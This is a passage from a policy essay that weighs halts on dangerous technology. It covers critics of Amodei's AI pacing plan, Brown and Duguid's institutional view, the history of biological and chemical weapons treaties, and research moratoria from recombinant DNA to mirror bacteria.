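The argument about authoritarian states counts against a halt by the democracies alone, but not one that China also joined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore asked, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, he disagrees with supporters of a ban mainly about diplomacy. If not, he disagrees with them about whether anyone can build such systems safely and whether the benefits justify trying. Mowshowitz found no explanation in Amodei’s essay of why Amodei was confident that Anthropic could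 build them safely.

### Too little restraint, or too much

Supporters of a halt agree with much of the plan but think it starts from the wrong default. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland welcomed the evaluators and the waiting period, but he thought a domestic slowdown could not be enough because getting the risk very low would take many years, longer than the American lead over China.

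Other critics doubted that anyone would enforce the plan. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf replied that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that society cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The November proposals partly meet this objection, since they would let the government block a model. Mowshowitz still worried that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without telling regulators much, and thought evaluators were not getting all the access companies had promised.

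President Trump opposed slowing down at all, warning that the United States could not risk giving up its lead over China (Asianet Newsable, *Slow Down AI?*). China was also hostile to the essay, which the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called an attempt to curb the country's development of AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). By November, however, according to Amodei, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and had recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

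David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, had a different objection. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought their models were dangerous. They were so far ahead, he argued, that they needed neither a new regulator nor an exemption from the antitrust laws that prevent competitors from coordinating. Fear of lawsuits and of losing customers already gave them good reason to be careful. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, went further and called the plan a cartel, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

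Sacks was right that the leading companies could do a good deal by themselves, and Anthropic's later delay is an example. But a voluntary slowdown can last only as long as their lead. Lawsuits are a weak protection against the worst outcomes because, as Forrest argued about nanotechnology, no company could pay for the damage. The cartel charge has some force against an agreement among rivals to slow down together, but less against the November proposals, which would exempt smaller companies and leave frontier companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules.

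### Institutions as brakes

Joy had written that people were entering the new century "with no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, a former director of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid thought he was looking in the wrong place for ways to control technology. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accused both optimists and pessimists of tunnel vision, by which they meant predicting the future from the technology alone and ignoring the people and institutions that reshape it.

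Their historical example is nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that households would soon run on their own supply of uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Technical problems, cost, public protest and regulation had all limited construction.

Genetically modified food, a more recent case, seemed unstoppable to supporters and opponents alike in the late 1990s. Within a few years, European regulators had put up barriers, protesters in India had attacked seed companies, and farmers were uprooting crops they feared nobody would buy. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, but dealing with contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions.

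Brown and Duguid applied the same reasoning to self-replication. A replicator depends on its surroundings, so people can fight it by changing those surroundings, as they fought disease with hand-washing and sanitary codes. They wanted society to create institutions for the new technologies, as it had created regulators for nuclear power. They saw value in Joy's warning, because a warning can prompt the action that prevents the disaster, but they considered his appeal to the consciences of individual scientists too weak. That criticism is slightly unfair, because Joy had also asked for treaties and inspections.

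The examples support Brown and Duguid's general point better than their reassurance about catastrophe. Society has many chances to block nuclear plants, which need construction permits, and modified corn, which needs customers, but someone secretly making a plague needs neither permits nor customers. Resistance to a technology can also stop useful work as easily as dangerous work, because shoppers and protesters react to what they dislike and may know little about the risk.

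Their own forecasts have also had mixed results. They were right that nanotechnological replicators were a long way off. But they thought computers were almost as far as ever from a five-year-old's command of language and common sense, and cited a 2000 conference where experts rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero on a scale of zero to five. Computers now converse fluently, and few AI researchers would be so dismissive today, so predictions that a technology will arrive slowly can suffer from tunnel vision too.

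*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper, makes a similar case about AI. It rejects the idea that technology determines its own future, predicts that the economic and social effects will take decades, and recommends resilience over drastic restrictions. If AI turns out to be as controllable as earlier technologies, drastic measures could do more harm than good. The Hugging Face break-in challenges the paper's view that people can and should remain in control. But within weeks it also led lawmakers to propose bills and companies to admit evaluators, the kind of response Brown and Duguid expected.

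The table compares these positions with the superintelligence ban and d/acc.

| Position | What it stops or delays | What it speeds up | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute guidelines | Replicators that can copy themselves in nature | Safer designs, monitoring and countermeasures | Developers at first, and later inspectors, insurers and courts |
| Differential technology development, as in Sandbrink and colleagues | Technologies that increase risk | Safety, defensive and substitute technologies | Research funders and regulators |
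| Pacing, as in Amodei | AI that outruns its safeguards, and the use of new models to build their successors | Alignment and security work | Companies voluntarily for now, and a government agency under the proposed law |
| Pause and negotiate, as in Lifland | AI research and development, until there is a deal with China or talks fail | International negotiation | Governments |
| Institutional response, as in Brown and Duguid | Whatever society comes to reject | New institutions | Regulators, courts, consumers and professional networks |
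| Superintelligence ban | Superintelligence and, in the American bill, its precursors | Nothing in particular, though most supporters want other AI to continue | Governments, with criminal penalties |
| d/acc | Little, except in an emergency | Defences that do not concentrate power | Courts through liability, and governments in an emergency |

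## When states renounced weapons

Joy's best evidence that a society can give up a dangerous technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he called a "shining example of relinquishment". The same history provides the best-known evidence for the argument that relinquishment drives development underground. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed, then broke it with a programme that the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* called by far the largest of its kind.

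### What the United States gave up

President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who debated Joy at Davos in January 2001, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the decision began with the biologist Matthew Meselson, a neighbour and friend of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Meselson persuaded Kissinger that the weapons endangered the United States more than any enemy, because the country would hardly ever want to use them and terrorists might get hold of some. Kissinger then persuaded Nixon. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* adds that Nixon was under growing pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. He kept a programme of defensive research, and the military destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 with reporters watching.

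The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) noted in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons, that after almost three decades the programme had failed to produce a weapon that suited the military's plans. Dyson added that biologists had never pushed for these weapons as physicists had pushed for the atomic bomb. The decision therefore shows that a government can renounce a weapon it has little use for. Joy's argument for relinquishment needed a stronger example, because companies and patients want genetic engineering.

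### The treaty and the secret expansion

Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet and US governments then negotiated the final text and removed both the research ban and the inspections. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but permits defensive work. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

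At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The aim was to use genetic engineering, then very new, to make germs more useful as weapons. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise but answered to a military directorate.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the standard history of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 2012. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they put the programme's workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

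Estimates of output are harder to compare, because some describe what the factories made and others what they could have made in a war. Leitenberg wrote that at least seven or eight plants stood ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving an order. Eden and colleagues repeat a defector's estimate that the factories actually produced hundreds of tons of anthrax and scores of tons of smallpox and plague.

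The programme was also less advanced than its tonnage suggests. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents, but its stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains rather than the engineered ones that had justified the expansion. Its delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States.

### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. Someone had removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it, so the plant ran for several hours without one. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the official toll as 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the true toll remains unknown.

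Western governments got their first detailed account ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory, defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to October 1989, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, puts it in March. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show he knew about it.

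His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect. Yeltsin promised to close the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but left them in place. That September, Russia agreed to let the Americans and British into its military laboratories, but talks on how to do this ended in 1996 without success. Western governments had more success at the former Biopreparat sites, where American and European money helped to convert the sites to civilian work, and the visits that came with the money gave outsiders some assurance about what the staff were doing.

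Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again denied that there had ever been an offensive programme. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Since 2021 the US State Department has assessed in its compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia also denies. Without access to the laboratories, outsiders cannot tell how much of the Soviet effort survived.

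### Did the treaty cause the violation?

The Soviet programme began in about 1928, long before the treaty, and was already secret, so the treaty was not what made it secret. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteriological weapons if its enemies did. Zilinskas writes that Soviet leaders considered this a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons.

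Zilinskas also gives reasons for the expansion that have little to do with the treaty. The military already had an organisation for this work and tended to copy any new Western technology. It thought the weapons might be useful in a war with the United States or China.

Soviet biologists, meanwhile, had fallen far behind the West and wanted money. The most influential of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines but would give full support to one weapon. Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but nearly all former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win over the political leadership.

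The order of events doesn't rule out the treaty as a partial cause, because Soviet leaders approved the expansion while they were negotiating the treaty. According to Zilinskas, the new weapons were attractive partly because no enemy would know about them or prepare a defence. Soviet leaders may have seen an opportunity in the treaty, since persuading other countries to relax could make cheating more valuable. But secrecy also had a drawback for Moscow, because a country cannot deter anyone with weapons it denies having. The pending ban did make the programme harder to see, because it led the Soviet Union to classify the programme even more highly than its nuclear one.

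The American renunciation is a separate possible cause. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out about the deception until early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

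Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their book that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 2014, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the deception influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it violated the treaty.

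Moscow would probably have been suspicious anyway. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists had to attend KGB briefings about an American programme that no longer existed. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials probably knew it had ended, but had no reason to tell the people whose budgets depended on the threat. If the renunciation encouraged the Soviet expansion at all, it was probably because so few people in Moscow believed it.

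On the present evidence, the convention failed to stop the Soviet programme but did not cause it. Although Dyson opposed Joy on most other things, he argued against the claim that bans drive work underground. He accepted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention extensively and that nobody could verify compliance, but thought the world was far better off with it. Without the convention, other governments would have no legal grounds to complain when they discovered a programme. The complaints of 1990 and 1991 achieved little under Gorbachev, but they led to Yeltsin's admission and the opening of the civilian sites.

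### Did secrecy make the work more dangerous?

Kurzweil's argument also predicts that secret work will be more hazardous than open work. Sverdlovsk seems to support this, but *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes it as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the treaty took effect. The other case it describes, a 1999 outbreak in the Russian town of Oblivskaya, rests on one former insider's allegation. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these two cases, especially since states hide accidents in secret programmes.

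The Soviet programme also had a serious accident long before the ban. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of a military institute, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine and then travelled to Moscow. He infected two other people, and all three died. The local health authorities quickly stopped the disease from spreading further, and the government moved the institute to an island.

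An openly run weapons plant could also have operated without a filter, so secrecy probably contributed less to the accident than to the harm that followed. A false story about meat could mislead doctors and residents about who was at risk. Secrecy also prevented other countries from learning from the accident or pressing the plant to improve.

Secrecy can also make a weapons programme less effective. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied why such programmes often disappoint the governments that pay for them. She emphasizes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. One of the bird flu experiments that alarmed governments in 2012 took ten years of preparation and four of research, but the published article was eight pages long and left out much of what the team had learned.

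Secrecy makes this kind of knowledge harder to pass on. The Soviet Union built its facilities far apart and strictly limited what each group could know. Officials focused on following procedures, and scientists sometimes faked results. In the 2014 book that Eden and colleagues reviewed, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the need for secrecy raised the cost of the Soviet programme and damaged its science. Secrecy also hindered Iraq's much smaller programme, which never produced a weapon that she judged capable of causing mass casualties.

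In her reply to the reviewers, she accepted that the convention had driven all remaining biological weapons programmes underground. Most analysts see this as a flaw, because hidden programmes are harder to detect. She thought it was also a benefit, because secrecy encourages bad organisation and bad science.

There is good evidence that secrecy makes this work harder, but nobody has separated its contribution to the failure from that of ordinary bad management. The Soviet programme also suffered from central planning, shortages and rivalry between institutions, while corruption and a lack of expertise held back the Iraqis. The American programme did not have to hide from a treaty, yet it also disappointed its military because of poor coordination and low priority.

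Her findings also weaken one of Joy's reasons for renouncing the weapons, that others could easily copy them. The Soviet Union did copy some American work. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme, and that the US military had been extremely careless about publishing technical details. But even with those ideas and a workforce of 65,000, the Soviet Union struggled to get the results it wanted. An American programme could therefore help a rival state without giving a terrorist group a usable weapon.

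One reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, asked why governments should not let hostile groups waste their money on something so difficult. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had both made working weapons, and that leaving a group alone would give it the stability it needed. Lynn Eden asked whether new gene-editing tools would reduce the need for tacit skill. If they do, secrecy will be a smaller handicap than it was for the Soviet Union.

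### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is closer to the small, reckless groups that worried Kurzweil. It had a lot of money and worked undisturbed for years, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought it operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. It tried to develop several biological agents but never turned any of them into a weapon. The cult lacked the necessary expertise, and it lost some of what it had when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

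Aum did make a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. The cult used it to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sarin used on the subway was impure, partly because the cult was hurrying to act before an expected police raid.

The Aum case is useful evidence about what a secret group can do, but not about the effects of a halt. Aum hid because it was planning murder, and the international ban on chemical weapons was not yet in force. The case supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that biological weapons are difficult to make in secret. It also shows that a group that fails with one technology may turn to an easier one, so banning a single kind of weapon can prevent less harm than it appears to.

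### A treaty with inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Unlike the biological treaty, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the inspectors verified their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

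Chemical disarmament is the strongest example of large-scale relinquishment, though the weapons were again ones that major powers had come to value less. Zilinskas quotes a senior Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, who said that chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons existed, but that the Soviet Union kept them because it could not let the United States get ahead. A treaty suits that kind of rivalry by letting each side give up weapons it holds mainly because the other side does.

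Inspectors can only confirm the destruction of weapons that they know about. The Soviet Union secretly developed a new family of nerve agents called Novichok, which the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in the early 1990s. Like the Soviet biological programme, this work began before the treaty that prohibited it. Russia never declared the agents. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, a Novichok agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. Another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

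Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed or destroyed. But international investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, several times the number Syria had declared.

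The war in Ukraine has brought further violations. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and the OPCW found a riot-control gas, which the convention bans in warfare, in samples from the Ukrainian front line. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The inspections have helped eliminate the large declared arsenals but have not stopped determined governments from keeping small secret stocks or using ordinary civilian chemicals as weapons.

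### What the cases suggest about c and k

The break-even test for a halt depends partly on the share of the danger it stops (c) and on how much more hazardous secrecy makes each project that continues (k). For chemical weapons, c looks high if danger is measured in tonnes of weapons, since the declared stockpiles have been destroyed, but lower if it is measured by willingness to use them, because Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

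The biological record is less favourable. Of the three large programmes that Dyson describes, the American and British ones ended and the Soviet one grew. If they are counted equally, c is about 0.67, and the halt reduced expected harm as long as secrecy and weaker defences together made the remaining danger less than three times as bad. Weighting them by staff would make c much lower, because the Soviet programme was so large. But both counts leave out programmes that other countries might have started without the ban.

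The test also assumes that a surviving project stays the same size, so the verdict on Joy's example depends heavily on whether the halt caused the Soviet expansion. If it did, c and k understate the halt's harm, but if the expansion would have happened anyway, it does not count as harm from the halt.

The evidence on k is mixed. Concealment probably made the Sverdlovsk accident worse, and the victims of an attack with unknown weapons would have been unprepared. Zilinskas thinks all the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for one, even though the convention allowed them to work on defences. But secrecy also made the weapons slower and more expensive to develop. For biological weapons that need large teams, k may well have been lower than assumed in the underground argument, and the record does not rule out a value below 1. It was probably higher for the Novichok agents, since a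 few people can carry out a poisoning with a small hidden supply.

Better evidence on the Soviet case probably exists, but most of it is in closed Russian archives. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 date from 1986 to 1992, too late to explain the original decision. Three kinds of record would help most:

- **Decision papers from 1969 to 1971.** These could show whether Soviet leaders expanded the programme because the United States had stopped, because they expected a treaty, or for reasons that had nothing to do with either.
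- **Budgets and plans from before November 1969.** If the military was already planning a similar expansion, neither Nixon's announcement nor the treaty can have been its main cause.
- **Accident records from before and after 1972.** Researchers could compare these with American records from the years when the United States still had a legal programme, to see whether the ban itself made Soviet laboratories less safe.

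## When civilian research was halted or restricted

Civilian halts test Joy's proposal more closely than disarmament does, because he wanted restraint from universities and companies as well as governments, and civilian researchers who are told to stop can look for another funder or country. These halts also test the argument that stopping research drives it underground, leaving it to people who are less careful or less supervised.

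### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, built a DNA molecule that contained the entire genome of a monkey virus known to cause tumours in rodents. He planned to put it into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

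In April 1974 Berg met a small group of leading biologists at MIT, including James Watson and David Baltimore. Their open letter, published in *Science* that July, asked for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to TIME's *Doomsday*, the request covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, which used animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first voluntary one in the history of science and as "universally observed".

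The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The participants had little data, and some prominent ones objected to any restrictions, but the group decided that the research should resume under strict guidelines. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

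Compliance was unusually easy. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and some of the people calling for the halt wanted to do them. The halt lasted about seven months, and everyone knew that a conference would review it. Most of the scientists also depended on public grants and had reason to fear that politicians would write harsher rules if scientists did not restrain themselves. TIME compared the letter to a 1939 attempt by a few physicists to persuade colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. That attempt failed at first because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not agree and published its results.

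Commercial pressure was also only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, was founded in 1976. A request for a moratorium might have met much more resistance a few years later. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and lost NIH grants as a result.

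Kurzweil counted the guidelines as a success because nobody had reported an accident. Taken literally, this is wrong, since laboratory workers have accidentally infected themselves with engineered strains of vaccinia, the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. His claim is easier to defend if limited to epidemics, since nobody has shown that a recombinant organism from a laboratory caused one. Even that is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because if most of the experiments were never very dangerous, as the NIH came to believe, there would have been few disasters without the guidelines anyway.

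Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop research together for a few months, but weaker evidence for lasting relinquishment, because they stopped in order to find a way to continue.

### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998, James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos, so opponents objected to the research on moral grounds, not because they feared a catastrophe. The case is still useful because economists have measured what happened to the research.

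In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing human embryonic stem cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. This was a weak form of relinquishment, because private donors, companies and state governments could still pay for any research their local laws permitted.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated the policy's effect by counting how many later papers each year cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy. They counted citations by American scientists separately from those by scientists elsewhere. The American share could have fallen even without the policy, because science was spreading to other countries, so they made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in 1998 after an American breakthrough, but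 the policy did not apply to it, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two kinds of work.

The method compares the ratio of American to foreign follow-up papers in stem cell research with the same ratio in RNA interference. If both ratios were 1 to 1 before the policy, and afterwards the ratio stayed at 1 to 1 for RNA interference but fell to 0.41 to 1 for stem cells, the American shortfall would be 59 percent, which was the estimate for 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 percent for 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

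Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities almost completely caught up after 2003, while those at other institutions only partly caught up. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep privately funded work physically separate from anything that used federal money, a separation that a poorer university could hardly afford. Working with colleagues abroad also helped, as the papers Americans wrote with them fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

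The 59 percent shortfall is a relative figure, so some of it could reflect faster growth abroad. The shortfall was already about 51 percent in 2001, too early for an announcement that August to explain most of it. Furman and colleagues think the disputed 2000 election had already discouraged scientists, and the new administration had frozen decisions on grant applications. When they used other stem cell research as the comparison, embryonic work fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a worse comparison because laboratories could move from embryonic cells to adult or animal ones, so the policy would affect both fields.

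*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted publications instead of citations and found no significant overall effect. Americans contributed to 34 percent of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. This result can be reconciled with the citation-based finding, because only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. The total therefore mostly reflects the period after American scientists had begun to recover.

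Much of the research moved to states and countries that welcomed it. By 2007 state governments were providing $250 million for it, and publications rose in the states that funded it and fell in the others. California produced 30 percent of the American papers. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them an opportunity.

Legal or cultural limits on the research itself seem to have had more effect than the American limit on funding. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries with such limits, including Germany, Italy and Japan. From 1999 to 2010, these countries produced only 11 percent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of other stem cell papers. The laws may not have caused the gap, since scientists in those countries may have shared the moral objections.

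This is strong evidence that work will move if money and permission are available elsewhere. It does not support the rest of Kurzweil's argument, because the scientists who continued worked at well-known universities, published their results and followed local rules. In the break-even test, the share stopped (c) was small and temporary, but the hazard factor (k) stayed close to 1.

### Heritable gene editing

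Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third edited child was born the following year.

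Most scientists in the field had agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Chinese guidelines prohibited it. He Jiankui did so anyway, without announcing it publicly. A Chinese court later found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, so he could not be sure that they would protect the resulting twin girls. Doctors also had safer ways to prevent the girls from catching the virus from their father.

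This case is one of the best examples of what Kurzweil feared. The scientist who broke the consensus avoided proper review, which made the work worse. The case also fits the unilateralist's curse, since he seems to have thought he was helping. But the secrecy ended as soon as he wanted credit, and the punishment was severe. Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* notes that he served three years in prison for "illegal medical practices". China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

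The next challenge came from two companies described by Palmgren (2025) in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Neither had said which diseases it would target. Both expected to use newer tools than He had used, such as base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. None of the three could run a trial in the United States, because Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Preventive has reportedly looked at places that would allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates.

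Scientific societies responded by asking for a longer halt. In May 2025, three groups representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies proposed a ten-year international moratorium (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). They repeated the call in November after news of the start-ups. In *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025), they rejected the claim that the technology was ready.

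The profession's disapproval has had some practical effect. Preventive failed to arrange a collaboration with at least one important research group. When Manhattan Genomics approached Fyodor Urnov, a leading gene-editing scientist, he told the company to stop. The company closed in March 2026, according to Undark (2026). But the same article described a meeting in California where one person predicted that historians would see the gathering as the moment humans took control of their own evolution. A company that recruits people with such views has less need of mainstream scientists.

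Laboratory research has meanwhile continued openly. In June 2026 the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium after Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported base editing in human embryos. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) described the Columbia work as exciting and aimed the moratorium at heritable use. His proposal is fine-grained relinquishment, but every improvement in the laboratory research makes heritable editing easier.

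In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026), Smith and Hunt restated the case for waiting at least ten years. They argued that there is little medical need, that the ethical and governance questions remain open, and that nobody has shown the method to be safe. An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells, and any unintended change could affect later generations.

The halt has mostly held, partly because medical need is limited. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without it. Demand could become much stronger if companies offered to make healthy children taller or more intelligent. As of 2026, the halt has broad professional support, but no worldwide treaty enforces it, and some companies hope to end it.

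### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids, the components of proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have every such molecule reversed.

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Several of the scientists had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal. Two of them, Kate Adamala and John Glass, wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the prospect had excited them until they learned how deadly mirror bacteria might be in the wild.

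Their concern comes from the way living things recognize each other. An immune system detects a germ by fitting its own molecules to the germ's, and it would have difficulty doing this with mirror-image molecules, just as a right-handed glove does not fit a left hand. The viruses and single-celled predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might have the same difficulty. Mirror bacteria would struggle to digest much of the food around them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *Microbial Primer*, a review of mirror bacteria, argues that an animal's body contains enough of these for the bacteria to grow. They would not need toxins or other special means of attack to be extremely dangerous, and they could infect a wide range of plants and animals.

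The obvious response would be to prepare a defence first, as Drexler and Esvelt advised for other threats. The scientists doubted that this would be enough:

- **Containment.** Secure laboratories reduce the chance of an escape but cannot rule out an accident or a deliberate release.
- **Medicine.** Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, and would find this far easier than making a mirror bacterium. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that antibiotics work much less well without help from the immune system. Nor could anyone keep treating wild plants and animals.
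- **Detection.** A British expert meeting in January 2025 concluded that current monitoring methods were not suited to the threat, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Esvelt's sewage monitors would probably miss mirror bacteria, because ordinary sequencing relies on enzymes that cannot read mirror DNA.

Joy's argument for relinquishment is strongest for mirror life. A single release might be irreversible, no adequate defense is in sight, and nobody has created it yet. There is also little to gain from creating it beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

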